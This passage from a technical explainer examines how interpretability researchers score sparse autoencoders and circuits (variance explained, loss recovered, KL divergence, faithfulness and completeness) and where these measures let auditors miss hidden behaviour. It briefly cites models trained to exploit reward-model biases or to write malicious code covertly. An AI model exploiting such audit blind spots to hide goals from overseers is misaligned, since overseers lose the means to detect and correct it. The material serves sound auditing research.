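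The mean activation is the same for every input, so it contains no information about the text, yet it recovers 62.5 percent of the loss on the zero scale. An all-zero activation is so different from what the later layers normally receive that the model in this example does about as badly as it would by guessing at random, which would give a loss of 10.8 nats with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Most of the zero scale therefore measures whether the stand-in roughly resembles an activation. Gao and colleagues also point out that even a very poor explanation gets a high score when the baseline loss is this high.

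Scores for different places in the model are hard to compare for a related reason. If the researcher deletes the output of a single MLP, the rest of the activation still passes through, and the loss may rise only from 2.0 to 2.1 nats. An SAE that raises the loss by 0.05 nats when it replaces that output would then recover only 50 percent, even though it adds a quarter as much loss as the good SAE in the table.

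The researcher also has to decide whether to splice in the SAE's reconstruction at the extreme tokens. Delisle and Tan trained some SAEs for GPT-2 with these tokens and others without them. The two kinds reconstructed ordinary tokens about equally well. When spliced in at every position, the SAEs trained without the extreme tokens gave a loss of 5.32 nats, compared with 4.11 for the others. So the model's predictions depend heavily on the extreme tokens, even though these tokens may carry little information about the text.

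Researchers can avoid the baseline by reporting the loss gap itself, which is the spliced loss minus the intact loss. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports both this gap and FVU for its SAEs on Google's Gemma 3 models, leaving out special tokens such as the one that marks the start of a text. But most people can't tell from a gap of 0.2 nats whether an explanation is any good.

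### The loss as an amount of training compute

Gao and colleagues proposed compute as a more intuitive unit. A language model's loss falls fairly predictably as its developer uses more compute for pretraining, the first phase of training, in which the model learns to predict text. A developer that has trained models of different sizes can therefore work out how much compute would produce a model with the same loss as the spliced one. If a tenfold cut in compute raises the loss by 0.1 nats near this level, the spliced loss of 2.2 in the example above corresponds to a hundredth of the intact model's compute.

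The best-known figure of this kind dates from 2024, when Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Replacing those activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Measured against a baseline that replaces the activations with zeros, the same SAE recovered 98.2 percent of the loss, a figure the paper gives only in a footnote. The modified model therefore looks almost intact by the second measure, despite looking much weaker than GPT-4 by the first.

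The compute figure is easy to misread. The last improvements in a large model's loss take a lot of compute, so a small gap in nats becomes a large gap in compute. The 10 percent figure therefore does not mean that the SAE explains 10 percent of GPT-4, or that 90 percent of what GPT-4 learned lies in the remainder. A spliced model may also make different errors from a smaller model with the same average loss. And the method requires a series of comparable models, which few people outside the large developers have. Even so, the compute figure is probably the better headline number, because a reader who knows nothing about baselines will not conclude from it that the explanation is nearly complete.

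### The loss can stay the same while the outputs change

Every figure based on the loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Call that token *y*, and write *p* for the intact model's probabilities and *q* for the spliced model's. The loss gap and the KL divergence are then

$$\text{loss gap}=\mathbb E\left[\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right]\qquad\qquad \text{KL}=\mathbb E\left[\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\right]$$

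where the sum runs over all tokens *v* in the vocabulary. Both average the same log ratio, but the loss gap weights it by what the text contains and the KL divergence by what the intact model expected.

Suppose the insurer's network is completing two letters, and the reply on file says "approved" in both. The intact network gives "approved" a probability of 50 percent in both letters. The spliced network gives it 80 percent in the first and 31.25 percent in the second. The improvement on the first letter exactly offsets the worsening on the second, so the average loss is 0.69 nats for both networks, the gap is zero, and loss recovered is 100 percent. But the spliced network makes approval more likely for one claimant and refusal more likely for the other. The KL divergence is 0.22 nats for the first letter and 0.08 for the second, and these can't cancel because KL divergence is never negative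 at any position.

Loss recovered and KL divergence would agree on average if the intact model had written the text itself, by sampling from its own probabilities. They can disagree on text written by people, which matters for an audit. For example, a model might slightly favor one company's products in a way that ordinary text does not. An SAE that omits this preference could bring the spliced model closer to ordinary text and lower its loss. The omission would then raise loss recovered, but it would also increase the KL divergence.

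*SAEBench* includes loss and KL-divergence versions of the score. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports scores of 99.1 to 99.3 percent for the loss and 98.4 to 98.5 percent for the KL divergence, using SAEs with 65,536 features at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. The shortfall is about twice as large for KL, but the two scores have different denominators, so this ratio doesn't measure how much cancellation took place. As the example of the two letters shows, a loss score of 1 doesn't guarantee that the SAE preserves the model's outputs exactly, although the paper describes a score of 1 on either scale that way.

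Researchers can also train for a low KL divergence. McDougall and colleagues gave some of their SAEs and transcoders a short final phase of training that minimized a weighted sum of the reconstruction error and the KL divergence after splicing. They continually rescaled the KL term to match the reconstruction term, so that the weights reflected the intended balance. They wanted to favor features that matter for the model's predictions over features that only explain variance. The KL divergence is also useful to auditors because, unlike a loss gap, it can bound how far the model's behavior has changed.

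### What published dictionaries reach

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) reported on three SAEs for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active per token on average, and each explained at least 65 percent of the variance. These feature counts are somewhat misleading, because about 65 percent of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

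More recent figures come mostly from open models. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds one for Qwen3-8B to those above.

| Model | Features | Active per token | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (base), layers 7, 18 and 30 | 65,536 | 50 | 67–76% of variance, without extreme tokens | Delisle and Tan |
| Qwen3-8B (base), layers 7, 18 and 30 | 65,536 | 100 | 72–79% of variance, without extreme tokens | Delisle and Tan |
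| Qwen-2.5-7B, middle layer | 14,336 | 64 | 99.96% of variance, 67% outside the dominant direction | Delisle and Tan |
| Qwen3-8B | about 65,000 | 87 | 98.9% of loss | *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* |

At layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, one group of SAEs leaves 28 to 33 percent of the ordinary variance unexplained, while others of the same size recover about 99 percent of the loss. The comparison is rough because the SAEs differ, but it suggests that a large unexplained remainder may barely affect loss recovered. On the other models that Delisle and Tan tested, SAEs with 64 active features left between 12 and 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. These figures are not obviously better than the one for Claude 3 Sonnet, although these SAEs are much smaller and use fewer features at a time. The results shouldn't be assumed to hold for larger models,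 because Gao and colleagues found that a larger model in the GPT-4 family needed a larger dictionary to reach the same reconstruction error.

Loss recovered is also too close to its ceiling to distinguish good SAEs from mediocre ones. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, an SAE trained on a hundredth of the data recovered 98.4 percent of the loss, while one trained on all the data recovered 98.9 percent with almost the same number of active features.

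Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat a good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient. Fidelity is one of eight measures in their benchmark, which also tests whether a single feature tracks a known concept and whether deleting a few features removes one concept without disturbing others. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that higher fidelity did not reliably mean better results on the other tests. The Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested dictionaries of increasing size, reconstructed slightly worse than its competitors but separated concepts substantially better. Because many of the scores depend strongly on L0, Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing designs at several L0 values between 20 and 200. McDougall and colleagues say there is still no consensus on a reliable measure of SAE quality.

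### Splicing several layers at once

All the figures so far come from replacing one activation at one layer and leaving the rest of the model intact. A researcher would have to replace activations at many layers in the same run to claim that a set of features explains the whole model. This is harder because each SAE or transcoder after the first receives an activation that already contains errors. It was trained only on activations from the intact model, so it may reconstruct the altered ones less well and pass on a larger error.

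If the model with an intact loss of 2.0 nats and a zero baseline of 10.0 had 36 layers, as many as Qwen3-8B, an SAE that recovers 99 percent of the loss at one layer would raise the loss by 0.08 nats. If the increases from 36 such SAEs simply added up, the loss would reach 4.9 nats, almost as high as when one layer's activation is replaced with its mean. The increases may not add up this way, because errors at different layers may partly cancel or compound. The researcher can't tell which from the single-layer scores, and has to measure the loss with all 36 SAEs spliced in at once.

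*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures reconstruction and replacement separately. Reconstruction is how well a transcoder matches the output of one MLP, measured by FVU. Replacement is how well the whole model with transcoders in it approximates the original, measured by KL divergence and by accuracy on the single most likely token. Transcoders for Gemma 3 had considerably higher KL divergence than matched ones for Llama and Qwen models at a similar number of active features. The paper attributes the difference partly to an extra normalization step that Gemma 3 applies after each MLP.

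Training the layers together is one possible remedy. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. This also helps when the model spreads a single concept over several layers, since separate dictionaries would each capture only part of it. However, the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, although they trained single-layer SAEs and transcoders for models up to 27 billion. Transcoders of either kind replace only the MLPs. The original attention heads still move information between positions, so even a perfect replacement score would leave that part of the computation unexplained.

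## What the dictionary leaves out

Variance explained and loss recovered measure how much an SAE leaves out, but not what it leaves out, so researchers study the remainder directly. An auditor would want to know whether it consists of features that a larger dictionary would find, noise that the model doesn't use, or computation that no list of features can describe.

### Predicting the remainder

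Missing features leave a recognizable pattern in the remainder. Suppose the three directions in the insurer's network are perpendicular and an SAE has learned only the language direction. The remainder is then the part of the activation along the other two directions, and multiplying the activation by a fixed matrix gives exactly that part.

Errors on a feature that the SAE has already learned look different. Suppose the feature's true strength is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the SAE returns strengths above 0.5 correctly but sets lower ones to zero. The remainder then equals the true strength up to 0.5 and is zero above that. The best straight-line fit to the true strength explains only 20 percent of the remainder's variance.

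Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used this difference to split the remainder. For each of 329 published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, they fitted a linear map from the activation to the SAE's remainder. On activations not used for the fit, the map predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the remainder, and less for SAEs with more features or more active features. A separate linear fit predicted 70 to 95 percent of the variation in the remainder's squared length. The abstract summarizes these results as predicting about half of the remainder and more than 90 percent of its norm (its length).

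The Gemma reconstructions were about 10 percent shorter than the activations, and this shrinkage could explain some of the predictability, but not all of it. If shrinkage were the only cause, the predicted remainder would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1, but the measured similarity was around 0.5.

Engels and colleagues call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error, and they looked for signs that the two differ in kind. One test measured how well a linear function could predict the squared length of each error. For example, two perpendicular features might each be either off or on, with strengths 3 and 1 when on. If both are on, the squared length is 9 + 1 = 10. Adding three times the first coordinate to the second also gives 10, and the same rule works when only one feature is on, so a linear function can predict the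 squared length of a sum of such features. The squared length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict than that of the linear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features.

They also trained a new SAE on each part. The one for the nonlinear error left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear error, and its features were slightly harder to describe. These differences are consistent with the length test, but they are small. An SAE can still reconstruct a good deal of the nonlinear error, so the split doesn't cleanly separate features from everything else.

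Engels and colleagues tested the split in a control experiment. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as if they were real activations, hid some of the features, and added known amounts of noise. Their method estimated the noise well, but it failed when they built the activations from random directions instead. The split is therefore trustworthy only if the missing features are arranged much like the ones SAEs have already found.

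When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction before splicing, the network recovered a share of its lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size, though possibly slightly more for the linear part. Both parts therefore affect performance, and at least some of the nonlinear error is more than noise that the model ignores.

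### The floor under the unexplained variance

As the dictionary grew, with the number of active features held fixed, the linear error in the middle layers shrank while the nonlinear error stayed about the same size. Engels and colleagues therefore divide the unexplained variance into three parts: error from features missing from the dictionary, which disappears as the dictionary grows; linear error that seems to persist at any dictionary size; and nonlinear error.

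For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 features active per token, they fitted a curve whose coefficients Shi and colleagues report:

$$\text{unexplained variance}=0.186+2.708\,w^{-0.317}$$

where *w* is the number of features in the dictionary. The second term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and 0.186 is the floor.

| Features in the dictionary | Unexplained variance | Amount above the floor |
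|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.125 |
| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.065 |
| About 1 million | 0.219 | 0.033 |
| 16 million (extrapolated) | 0.200 | 0.014 |
| 850 million (extrapolated) | 0.190 | 0.004 |

Halving the unexplained variance above the floor takes about nine times as many features. At a million features, the floor already accounts for 85 percent of the unexplained variance.

Gao and colleagues had also needed a constant term to fit their reconstruction errors. They suspected that activations contain a component with no structure that a sparse dictionary could use. To test this, they trained SAEs on Gaussian noise with the same number of dimensions as GPT-2 small's activations. Shi and colleagues report that the error scaled as the dictionary's width to the power of about −0.04 on the noise and −0.26 on the real activations. At those rates, a dictionary ten times wider reduces the error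 by 9 percent on noise and 45 percent on activations. The error from a noise-like component would therefore hardly shrink as the dictionary grew, and on a graph it would look much like a constant.

One reason not to treat 0.186 as a proven limit is that a curve with no floor can match the fit almost perfectly. The curve 7.8*w*^−0.5 + 0.37*w*^−0.04, where *w* is the number of features, stays within 0.002 of the fitted curve between 16,384 and a million features. Its second term shrinks as slowly as the error on Gaussian noise. This curve drops below 0.186 at about 35 million features and reaches 0.12 at a trillion. We have no particular reason to believe it is the right curve, but it would be very hard to tell apart from one with a floor using only measurements between 16,384 and a million features.

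The floor is also specific to one way of building dictionaries. The fit holds the number of active features at about 60, and allowing more would reduce the unexplained variance. At some other layers, the nonlinear error seemed to fall as the dictionary grew. The theory of superposition doesn't set a limit either. Shi and colleagues explain that its best-known bound on interference between features applies to estimating feature strengths with a linear map, whereas an SAE's encoder is nonlinear.

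For someone who plans to use ordinary SAEs, it makes little difference whether the unexplained error has a true floor or keeps falling very slowly as the dictionary grows, because nobody is going to train a dictionary with a trillion features. But it matters for deciding whether a different method might do better.

### Features too rare to learn

The term "dark matter" first referred to features that nobody had found. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah described an SAE with 13 million features, including some for San Francisco neighborhoods. Claude could also give information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah estimated that each neighborhood contained at least a hundred such places, so there should be at least a hundred times as many features for them as for neighborhoods, each correspondingly rarer. He thought these rare features might be the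 vast majority, and those below some frequency might be impossible to find without much more efficient methods.

Templeton and colleagues found a similar gap in Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name every London borough, but their SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60 percent of them.

Olah's estimate assumes that the model has a separate feature for each place it knows about. The model might instead represent a coffee shop by combining features for its street, its type of business and the words in its name, all of which could already be in the dictionary. In that case, the dictionary could be missing far fewer features than estimated.

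A single rare feature has almost no effect on variance explained. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a million and makes up 1 percent of the activation's squared size when it is active. Leaving it out lowers variance explained by about a hundred-millionth. Leaving out ten million such features lowers it by 10 percent, because about ten of them are active per token. The absent features in the fit by Engels and colleagues could therefore be a huge number of concepts that each have almost no effect on the score. In experiments on synthetic data, where the true features are known, SAEs also recover the rare ones worst.

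A small dictionary for a narrow subject is an alternative to a huge one and takes less compute. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, started with about 9,200 tokens of physics papers and searched a general corpus for similar text. They then trained an existing SAE further on the 13.9 million tokens they found. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keywords, especially when they tested the SAE on physics text in a different format. The specialized SAE had features for a much larger share of the rare physics terms than an SAE trained further on the whole corpus.

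They also tried a training objective that gives more weight to the tokens with the largest errors:

$$\tilde L=\frac1t\ln\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{tL_i}\right)$$

Here *L*ᵢ is the SAE's ordinary training loss on token *i*, and a larger *t* gives high losses more weight. Suppose 99 tokens have a loss of 1 and one rare token has a loss of 5. The plain average is 1.04, and learning the rare token would barely lower it. With *t* = 2, the objective is 2.7, and most of it comes from the rare token. Muhamed and colleagues found that training with this objective made the SAE better at detecting rare concepts but gave less precise control over individual ones.

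In a practical test, a specialized SAE was used to remove gender information from a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies. Accuracy on the group the classifier handled worst was 12.5 percent higher than with a general SAE.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) measured the linear and nonlinear error of SAEs trained for Gemma 2 on 195,000 medical questions and answers, and compared them with general SAEs of the same size. The medical SAEs explained 15 to 20 percent more of the variance and left less linear error, so a larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear. We would expect this if much of the linear error consists of missing features, since a dictionary that covers fewer subjects has room for more features of each. But exam questions are also more uniform than general text, which alone makes them easier to reconstruct. O'Neill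 and colleagues, who work at the company Parsed, conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a subject requires. A small linear error is weak evidence for this, because it depends on which questions they sampled and because some nonlinear error remains.

Specialized dictionaries help an auditor who already has a suspicion. An auditor worried about medical advice or toxic language can collect examples and train a dictionary on similar text, but cannot do this for a goal they have not thought of.

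### Dense structure, curves and training faults

Some error persists as the dictionary grows, and missing features can't easily explain it. Engels and colleagues suggest that an activation contains a dense component in addition to its sparse sum of features. This component could be noise, or information spread over so many dimensions that a few features cannot reproduce it.

Some concepts may lie along curves. Suppose the model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, and every time is equally common. A dictionary with eight evenly spaced directions, only one of which is active at a time, leaves about 5 percent of the squared size unexplained. With sixteen directions, the figure is 1.3 percent. The error approaches zero as more directions are added, so a curve alone doesn't impose a minimum error above zero. But the dictionary now uses sixteen features for one quantity, and a limit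 on active features may prevent it from representing several curves at once. Shi and colleagues describe a real model that represents the number of characters in a line of text along a curve.

Part of the remainder may also come from flaws in the SAE itself. Dead features, which are never active, waste part of the dictionary, and shrinkage adds to the remainder. Engels and colleagues tested whether the encoder was a cause by replacing it with a slower search for the best features for each activation, while keeping the dictionary and the number of active features the same. The unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 percent, but the nonlinear error hardly changed.

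That result fits poorly with the paper's hypothesis that most of the nonlinear error comes from mistakes the SAE makes on features it has learned. If the hypothesis is right, the mistakes probably lie in the learned directions and not in how the encoder chooses among them. Some of the error might also come from earlier in the model. SAE reconstructions from the components just before layer 20 predicted between 4 and 14 percent of the nonlinear error at that layer, and up to about 10 percent of the whole remainder. Using these predictions could slightly reduce the error nodes in feature graphs, but most of the remainder would still be unexplained.

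### Small components with large effects

Averaged over ordinary text, loss rises in proportion to the size of the error for two large parts of the remainder, but this doesn't apply to every direction within them. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which the direction with the highest variance at one site had no functional effect after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 features for this direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's outputs instead of its activations used two.

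The opposite case appears in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. Its authors looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a given word. For each layer, they computed how a small change in the activation affects the model's final activations at the current and later positions, and averaged this over a thousand prompts:

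$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Multiplying *J*ₗ by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction, called a J-lens vector, for each token in the vocabulary. The J-space is the set of all activations that are weighted sums of a small number of J-lens vectors, with nonnegative weights.

In the main experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. To get a vector for a concept such as soccer, they took the model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average over a hundred other concepts. They then split this vector into the closest combination of 16 J-lens vectors, called the J-space component, and a remainder. The J-space component held a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the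 variance.

Next, they swapped the component for the model's chosen item with the component for another item, such as rugby. This put the new item among the model's five most likely answers on 59 percent of trials. Swapping the rest of the concept vector, about 93 percent of it, worked on only 5 percent of trials, and that effect disappeared when they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the two words directly worked on 88 percent of trials.

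The experiment's design favors the J-space in two ways. J-lens vectors are by definition the directions that affect which words the model produces, and the experiment measures which word it produces. The researchers also rescaled every change to the same size. A J-space component with 6 or 7 percent of the variance is normally about a quarter as long as the rest of the concept vector, so rescaling makes it about four times larger relative to the rest. The result therefore shows that the J-space component has far more effect for its size, but not how much each part contributes at its natural strength.

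Shi and colleagues also note that the experiment used proprietary models and that they found no independent replication. *JLence*, a personal coding project, is presented as a reproduction of the method and its experiments on small open models, but it provides only weak initial evidence that the results replicate.

Even with these reservations, the experiment shows how an SAE could explain 93 percent of a concept vector's variance and still miss the part that determines the answer. We don't know whether real SAEs do this. In the paper, only a small fraction of SAE features aligned with the J-space. Shi and colleagues point out that this fraction doesn't measure how well a reconstruction preserves the J-space component, because several features could reproduce it together.

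The question matters for auditing because the J-lens finds some of the things an auditor would look for. In a model trained to exploit biases in reward models, the lens returned words such as "reward" and "bias". In a model trained to write malicious code, it returned "secretly" and "trick". But the J-space component never accounted for more than 10 percent of the activations' variance.

### Looking for safety-relevant information in the remainder

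A direct test would train one simple classifier on the remainder alone to detect, say, whether the model is lying, and another on the reconstruction. To show that the SAE had missed something, a researcher would need to find that the classifier does worse on the reconstruction. Success on the remainder would not be enough, because an SAE that returns a feature at half its true strength leaves the other half in the remainder, and a classifier could find the feature in either place.

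Evidence from interventions is less direct. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) reports that after researchers suppress a behavior by controlling SAE features, the behavior can return while those features are still under control. The paper traces this return to the remainder that the SAE leaves out. An auditor who watched only the labeled features could miss the change, even if the SAE had a correctly labeled feature for the behavior.

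## Attributing behavior to named features

Variance explained and loss recovered are averages over all kinds of text, but an auditor often wants to know what in the network produces one particular behavior, such as refusing a claim. A circuit is a set of components that a researcher claims is responsible for the behavior. To score a circuit, the researcher disables everything outside it and measures how much of the behavior remains.

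### A circuit for one task

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit they found contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that the name John has already occurred, others use this to steer attention away from John, and the "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output. Munigety's SAE experiment used the same task.

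Wang and colleagues measure performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Let *F*(*M*) be its average over many sentences in the full model *M*, and *F*(*C*) its average with every attention head outside the circuit *C* disabled. Circuit faithfulness is how close *F*(*C*) comes to *F*(*M*). The full model averages 3.56 and the circuit falls 0.46 short, so the circuit reaches 87 percent of the full model's average.

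This figure covers less of the computation than it seems to. To disable a head, Wang and colleagues replace its output with its average over sentences that have the same template but three unrelated names. The average doesn't show which name is right, but it preserves whatever these sentences have in common, including the fact that a name should come next. The circuit therefore has to explain why the model outputs Mary rather than John, but not why it outputs a name at all. They also left all the MLPs running. When they disabled every MLP after the first one, the model could no longer do the task, so the 26 heads depend on a lot of computation that the circuit doesn't describe.

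### Faithful but incomplete

Measuring faithfulness cannot reveal a second mechanism the researcher has missed. Suppose a network has two separate routes to the right name, and either one is enough for a logit difference of 4. A researcher who has found only route A has a perfectly faithful circuit. The researcher can detect the omission by removing route A from both the circuit and the full model.

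| Removed | Logit difference of the circuit | Logit difference of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| Route A | 0 | 4 |

Wang and colleagues define circuit completeness through this test. For any set *K* of components in the circuit, they compute

$$\text{incompleteness}(K)=\left|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\right|$$

where *C* \ *K* is the circuit without *K* and *M* \ *K* is the full model without *K*. The circuit is complete if this number is small for every possible *K*. Taking *K* to be route A in the example gives |0 − 4| = 4.

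GPT-2 small has backup components of this kind. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over their function. They added eight backup heads to the circuit. Similarly, if an auditor deletes the components thought to produce a suspected goal and the behavior continues, those components may have been irrelevant, or others may have taken over their function.

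The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test every *K*. When Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, the gap between the circuit and the model stayed small. They then searched for larger gaps by adding one component at a time to *K*, each time choosing the one that widened the gap most. The largest gap they found was 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original logit difference. Most of the subsets found this way mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

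A simpler circuit, which left out the backup heads and some of the heads that lower the score of the right name, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. By that measure it was at least as good as the 26-head circuit, but even tests on random subsets showed that it was incomplete. Measuring faithfulness therefore did not reveal that a whole class of components was missing, and the random tests missed gaps that a deliberate search later found.

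Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the right name by discarding the one that occurs twice, then mentioning Mary twice should cause errors. They added a sentence mentioning Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one where John gives something away. The model rated the wrong name as more likely 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent on the original sentences and 0.4 percent when the added sentence mentioned John instead. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit. Still, correctly predicting behavior on new inputs provides evidence for the circuit that a faithfulness percentage on the original inputs can't.

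### How the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the same circuit again with small changes to the method. They found that each of these choices moved the result:

- Disabling the connections between components, instead of whole components, gave substantially higher scores.
- Replacing an activation with its value on one other sentence, instead of an average over many, gave lower scores.
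- Ablating at every token position, instead of only the positions that the circuit's description specifies, also gave lower scores.
- Averaging over more sentences to compute the replacement value gave higher scores.

Some combinations produced scores above 100 percent, meaning the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does. Others produced scores below 0, meaning the circuit favors the wrong name. The combination that best matches the original hypothesis, with connections at specific token positions, had a median well over 100 percent. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method, so readers can't assume that two published faithfulness scores are comparable.

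The score also depends on whether we average the logit differences before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the ratio of the averages is 100 percent. The ratios for the individual sentences are 75 and 200 percent, which average 137.5 percent. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of the averages, which gives lower scores on their data.

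The example also shows how an average can hide failures on individual inputs. For the real circuit, scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average, and the worst case usually matters more to an auditor.

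Testing ablations on a network whose circuit is known doesn't settle which ablation is correct, because the circuit itself can depend on the ablation. Miller and colleagues found this with tiny transformers that a compiler had built from short programs. One of them computes, at each position in a text, the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which doesn't depend on the text. Swapping in activations from another text preserves the position information, so the circuit doesn't need this connection, but replacing the activations with zeros removes the information, so the circuit does need it. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make errors on these networks, but all three recovered the correct circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined it using the same kind of ablation as the methods.

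The choice of ablation therefore helps determine what a circuit explains. Zero ablation is better for studying why GPT-2 outputs a name at all, and mean ablation is better for studying why that name is Mary.

An audit that uses mean ablation can miss a constant bias in a network's behavior. Suppose the insurer's network pushes every reply slightly toward refusal. Mean ablation preserves this push because it is the same on every letter, so a circuit can be perfectly faithful without containing any of the components that produce the push. Zero ablation would remove the push, but it would also remove everything else the letters have in common and leave later layers with activations unlike any they normally receive.

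Choosing the test sentences raises similar difficulties. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for automatically found circuits that keep 5 percent of GPT-2's connections. One circuit, found on sentences about two people, scored 0.07 on such sentences, −0.41 on a variant with filler, and −0.62 on sentences about three people. These lower scores are weak evidence of a failure to generalize, because the circuit scored so low even on two-person sentences. Another circuit, found on a different variant of the task, did better on the two-person sentences, scoring 0.42.

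### Circuits made of features

Attention heads are not labeled concepts, and a single head can take part in many unrelated computations. Marks, Rager and colleagues therefore built circuits from SAE features in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained SAEs on three activations in every layer of Pythia-70M: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream, which is the running total that both outputs are added to. They then rewrote each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus a remainder. This leaves the model's outputs unchanged but makes each feature and each remainder a separate node that a researcher can disable. The remainder nodes are called error nodes.

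The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. For the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers", for example, the measure *m* is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The effect of a node is the change in *m* when the researcher gives the node the value it has on the other input. There are too many nodes to test individually, so Marks and colleagues estimate all the effects from gradients:

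$$\text{effect}\approx\nabla_a m\cdot(a'-a)$$

where *a* is the node's value on the current input and *a*′ its value on the other one. In practice they take the gradient at ten points along the way from *a* to *a*′, which is slower but more accurate. The circuit consists of the nodes whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold.

Measuring one node at a time can miss redundant mechanisms, even if the estimates are perfect. In the network with two routes, disabling either route alone leaves the logit difference at 4. Each route therefore has a measured effect of zero, and neither is included in the circuit.

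Marks and colleagues measure faithfulness on the usual scale, where the model with every node set to its average scores 0 and the full model scores 1. They score only nodes from layer 2 onward, because earlier layers mostly handle specific words, which may not reappear in the test sentences.

Fewer than 100 nodes were enough to explain most of the model's performance, whereas circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. *RelP* (2025), which tests another way of estimating the effects with the same SAEs, gives the first figure as about 100 features. That wording slightly overstates the role of features, because the nodes can include error nodes, each of which holds a whole vector of unexplained activation. Marks and colleagues say this makes the comparison with neurons unfair.

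They therefore also scored circuits without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best performance any circuit could reach. Yet each residual-stream SAE, measured by itself, explains 85 to 96 percent of the variance and recovers 92 to 97 percent of the loss. This is direct evidence that small unexplained remainders at several layers can together be essential to the model's performance.

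However, disabling a few of the circuit's features eliminated the model's performance even with every error node in place. The model seems to need both the features and the remainders, so showing that a behavior depends on labeled features does not show that the unlabeled part is irrelevant.

Marks and colleagues use that last experiment to measure completeness. They disable the whole circuit and score what is left of the model, and the ideal score is 0. This is the test by Wang and colleagues with *K* set to the entire circuit. It would expose a second, independent route, but it can miss a backup that shares some of its inputs with the circuit. In GPT-2 small, the name movers and their backups both rely on the heads that steer attention away from John. Suppose a circuit included those heads and the name movers but not the backups. Disabling the whole circuit would deprive the backups of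 the information they need, so performance would collapse and the circuit would look complete.

People didn't label the circuits that explained most of the behavior. For their main case study, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until the circuit was small enough to annotate by hand. The study used sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete" and not with "managers". In the resulting 86-node circuit, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the end of the clause and carry the subject's number forward to the verb. This account is sensible, but the circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning that it restores about a fifth of the performance that the baseline lacks.

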